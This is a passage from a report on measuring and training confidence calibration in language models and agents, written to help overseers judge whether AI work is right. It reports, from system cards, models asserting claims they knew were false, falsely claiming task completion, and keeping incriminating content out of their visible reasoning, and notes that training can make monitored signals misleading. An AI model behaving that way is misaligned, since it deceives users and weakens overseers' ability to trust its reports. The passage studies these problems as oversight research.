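After seeing this, the researcher trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same answers but shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. The trained model stated either 5% or 95% confidence, about equally often. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77% would remove most of that error. More seriously, the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

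The study compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. That figure comes from counting how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key. In practice, an overseer doesn't have the key and can only count how many samples agree.

On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%, a larger gain than confidence training on trivia is likely to produce. The training changed the layout of the answers, and the study used a different script to read each version, so the accuracy gain may reflect format more than knowledge.

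### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A number at the end comes too late to prevent a mistake along the way. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a model to write an explicit marker of uncertainty when its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't change the answer and the chance of being right is $q$, using it pays when

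$$3.5\,q > 5\,q - 2\,(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is below about 57%. The rewards therefore set a threshold, and a developer with costlier errors could choose a higher one.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably largely because the share of responses ending with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. A small probe then used the activations around the marker to determine when to look up documents. With the probe, the trained system triggered a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88.2%), compared with 128 of 848 (15.1%) for the untrained one.

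For comparison, the researchers also trained a model to state a confidence at the end, using the same reward as RLCR. This lowered the ECE to 0.036 on the same five question sets as the temperature-scaling test, and left only 3.2% of wrong answers above 50%. Stated confidence was also the more efficient trigger for searching, giving 41.6% right answers with searches on 48.1% of questions, compared with 40.9% and 61.4% for the marker. The marker's early warning should be more useful in long agentic tasks, where it can save more work, but Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions.

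### Rewarding an agent for predicting the outcome

Hathidara trained confidence directly in the agentic format. An agent running on Qwen2.5 7B carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and stated at every step its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each training task. Each step of an attempt earned a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, plus small rewards for format and for varied confidence values.

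Four versions of this training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 without lowering the success rate of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Because failed attempts run longer, only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Training brought average confidence closer to that figure, from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 5.7% at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, where lower is better, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

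The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence of discrimination. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of them with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The gain came from recognising hard tasks rather than good attempts, so an overseer could use the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not which of several attempts to accept.

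Counting the steps in a whole attempt separated success from failure at least as well as the trained confidence did, because failing agents keep going. Any overseer can try the step count first, though it is useless in the opening steps.

Hathidara repeated the training in a second text game, TextWorld. Confidence over the first three steps again became better at separating attempts at the same task, with AUROC rising by 0.070. Because the agent was also trained in TextWorld, this shows that the method works in two environments but does not show that confidence learned in one carries over to the other.

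### Can training distort the signal?

A company might reward its model for appearing confident, perhaps because customers prefer firm answers. The training methods above rewarded accuracy instead, so they offer only indirect evidence of what such a reward would do. The closest case is the failed version of the distillation experiment, where a filter meant to protect accuracy led the model to state high confidence everywhere.

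In a version of Hathidara's work that trained on recorded attempts, the untrained agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, and token probabilities tended to be higher on steps that led to failure. Their AUROC was 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in a simulated web shop. Training that improves one signal can therefore make another misleading, so an overseer who monitors token probabilities needs to test them again after every round of training.

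Training a model to seem more confident could also distort the results of HTC and activation probes. Neither method depends on what the agent states, but training changes token probabilities and activations as well, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mammen and colleagues tested their methods on a model trained this way.

### What laboratories publish

Overseers could skip some of this work if developers published calibration results for each format, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine recent model families. Two system cards (safety reports released with a model) show what developers emphasised in September 2026.

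The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. In simulated use, it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. However, it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert low-harm claims that it knew were false. This suggests that a company's instructions can influence what a model tells users, though the finding concerns assertions rather than probabilities.

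OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which is a reason for overseers not to treat reasoning without visible doubts as a sign that the work is sound. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

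These results help an overseer choose a model, but they don't give the probability that a particular piece of work is right. How often a model declines to answer reflects one threshold on one kind of question. A drop in false completion claims is closer to what the overseer of an agent needs, but the overseer would still have to know how often the work is right when the model says it is finished.
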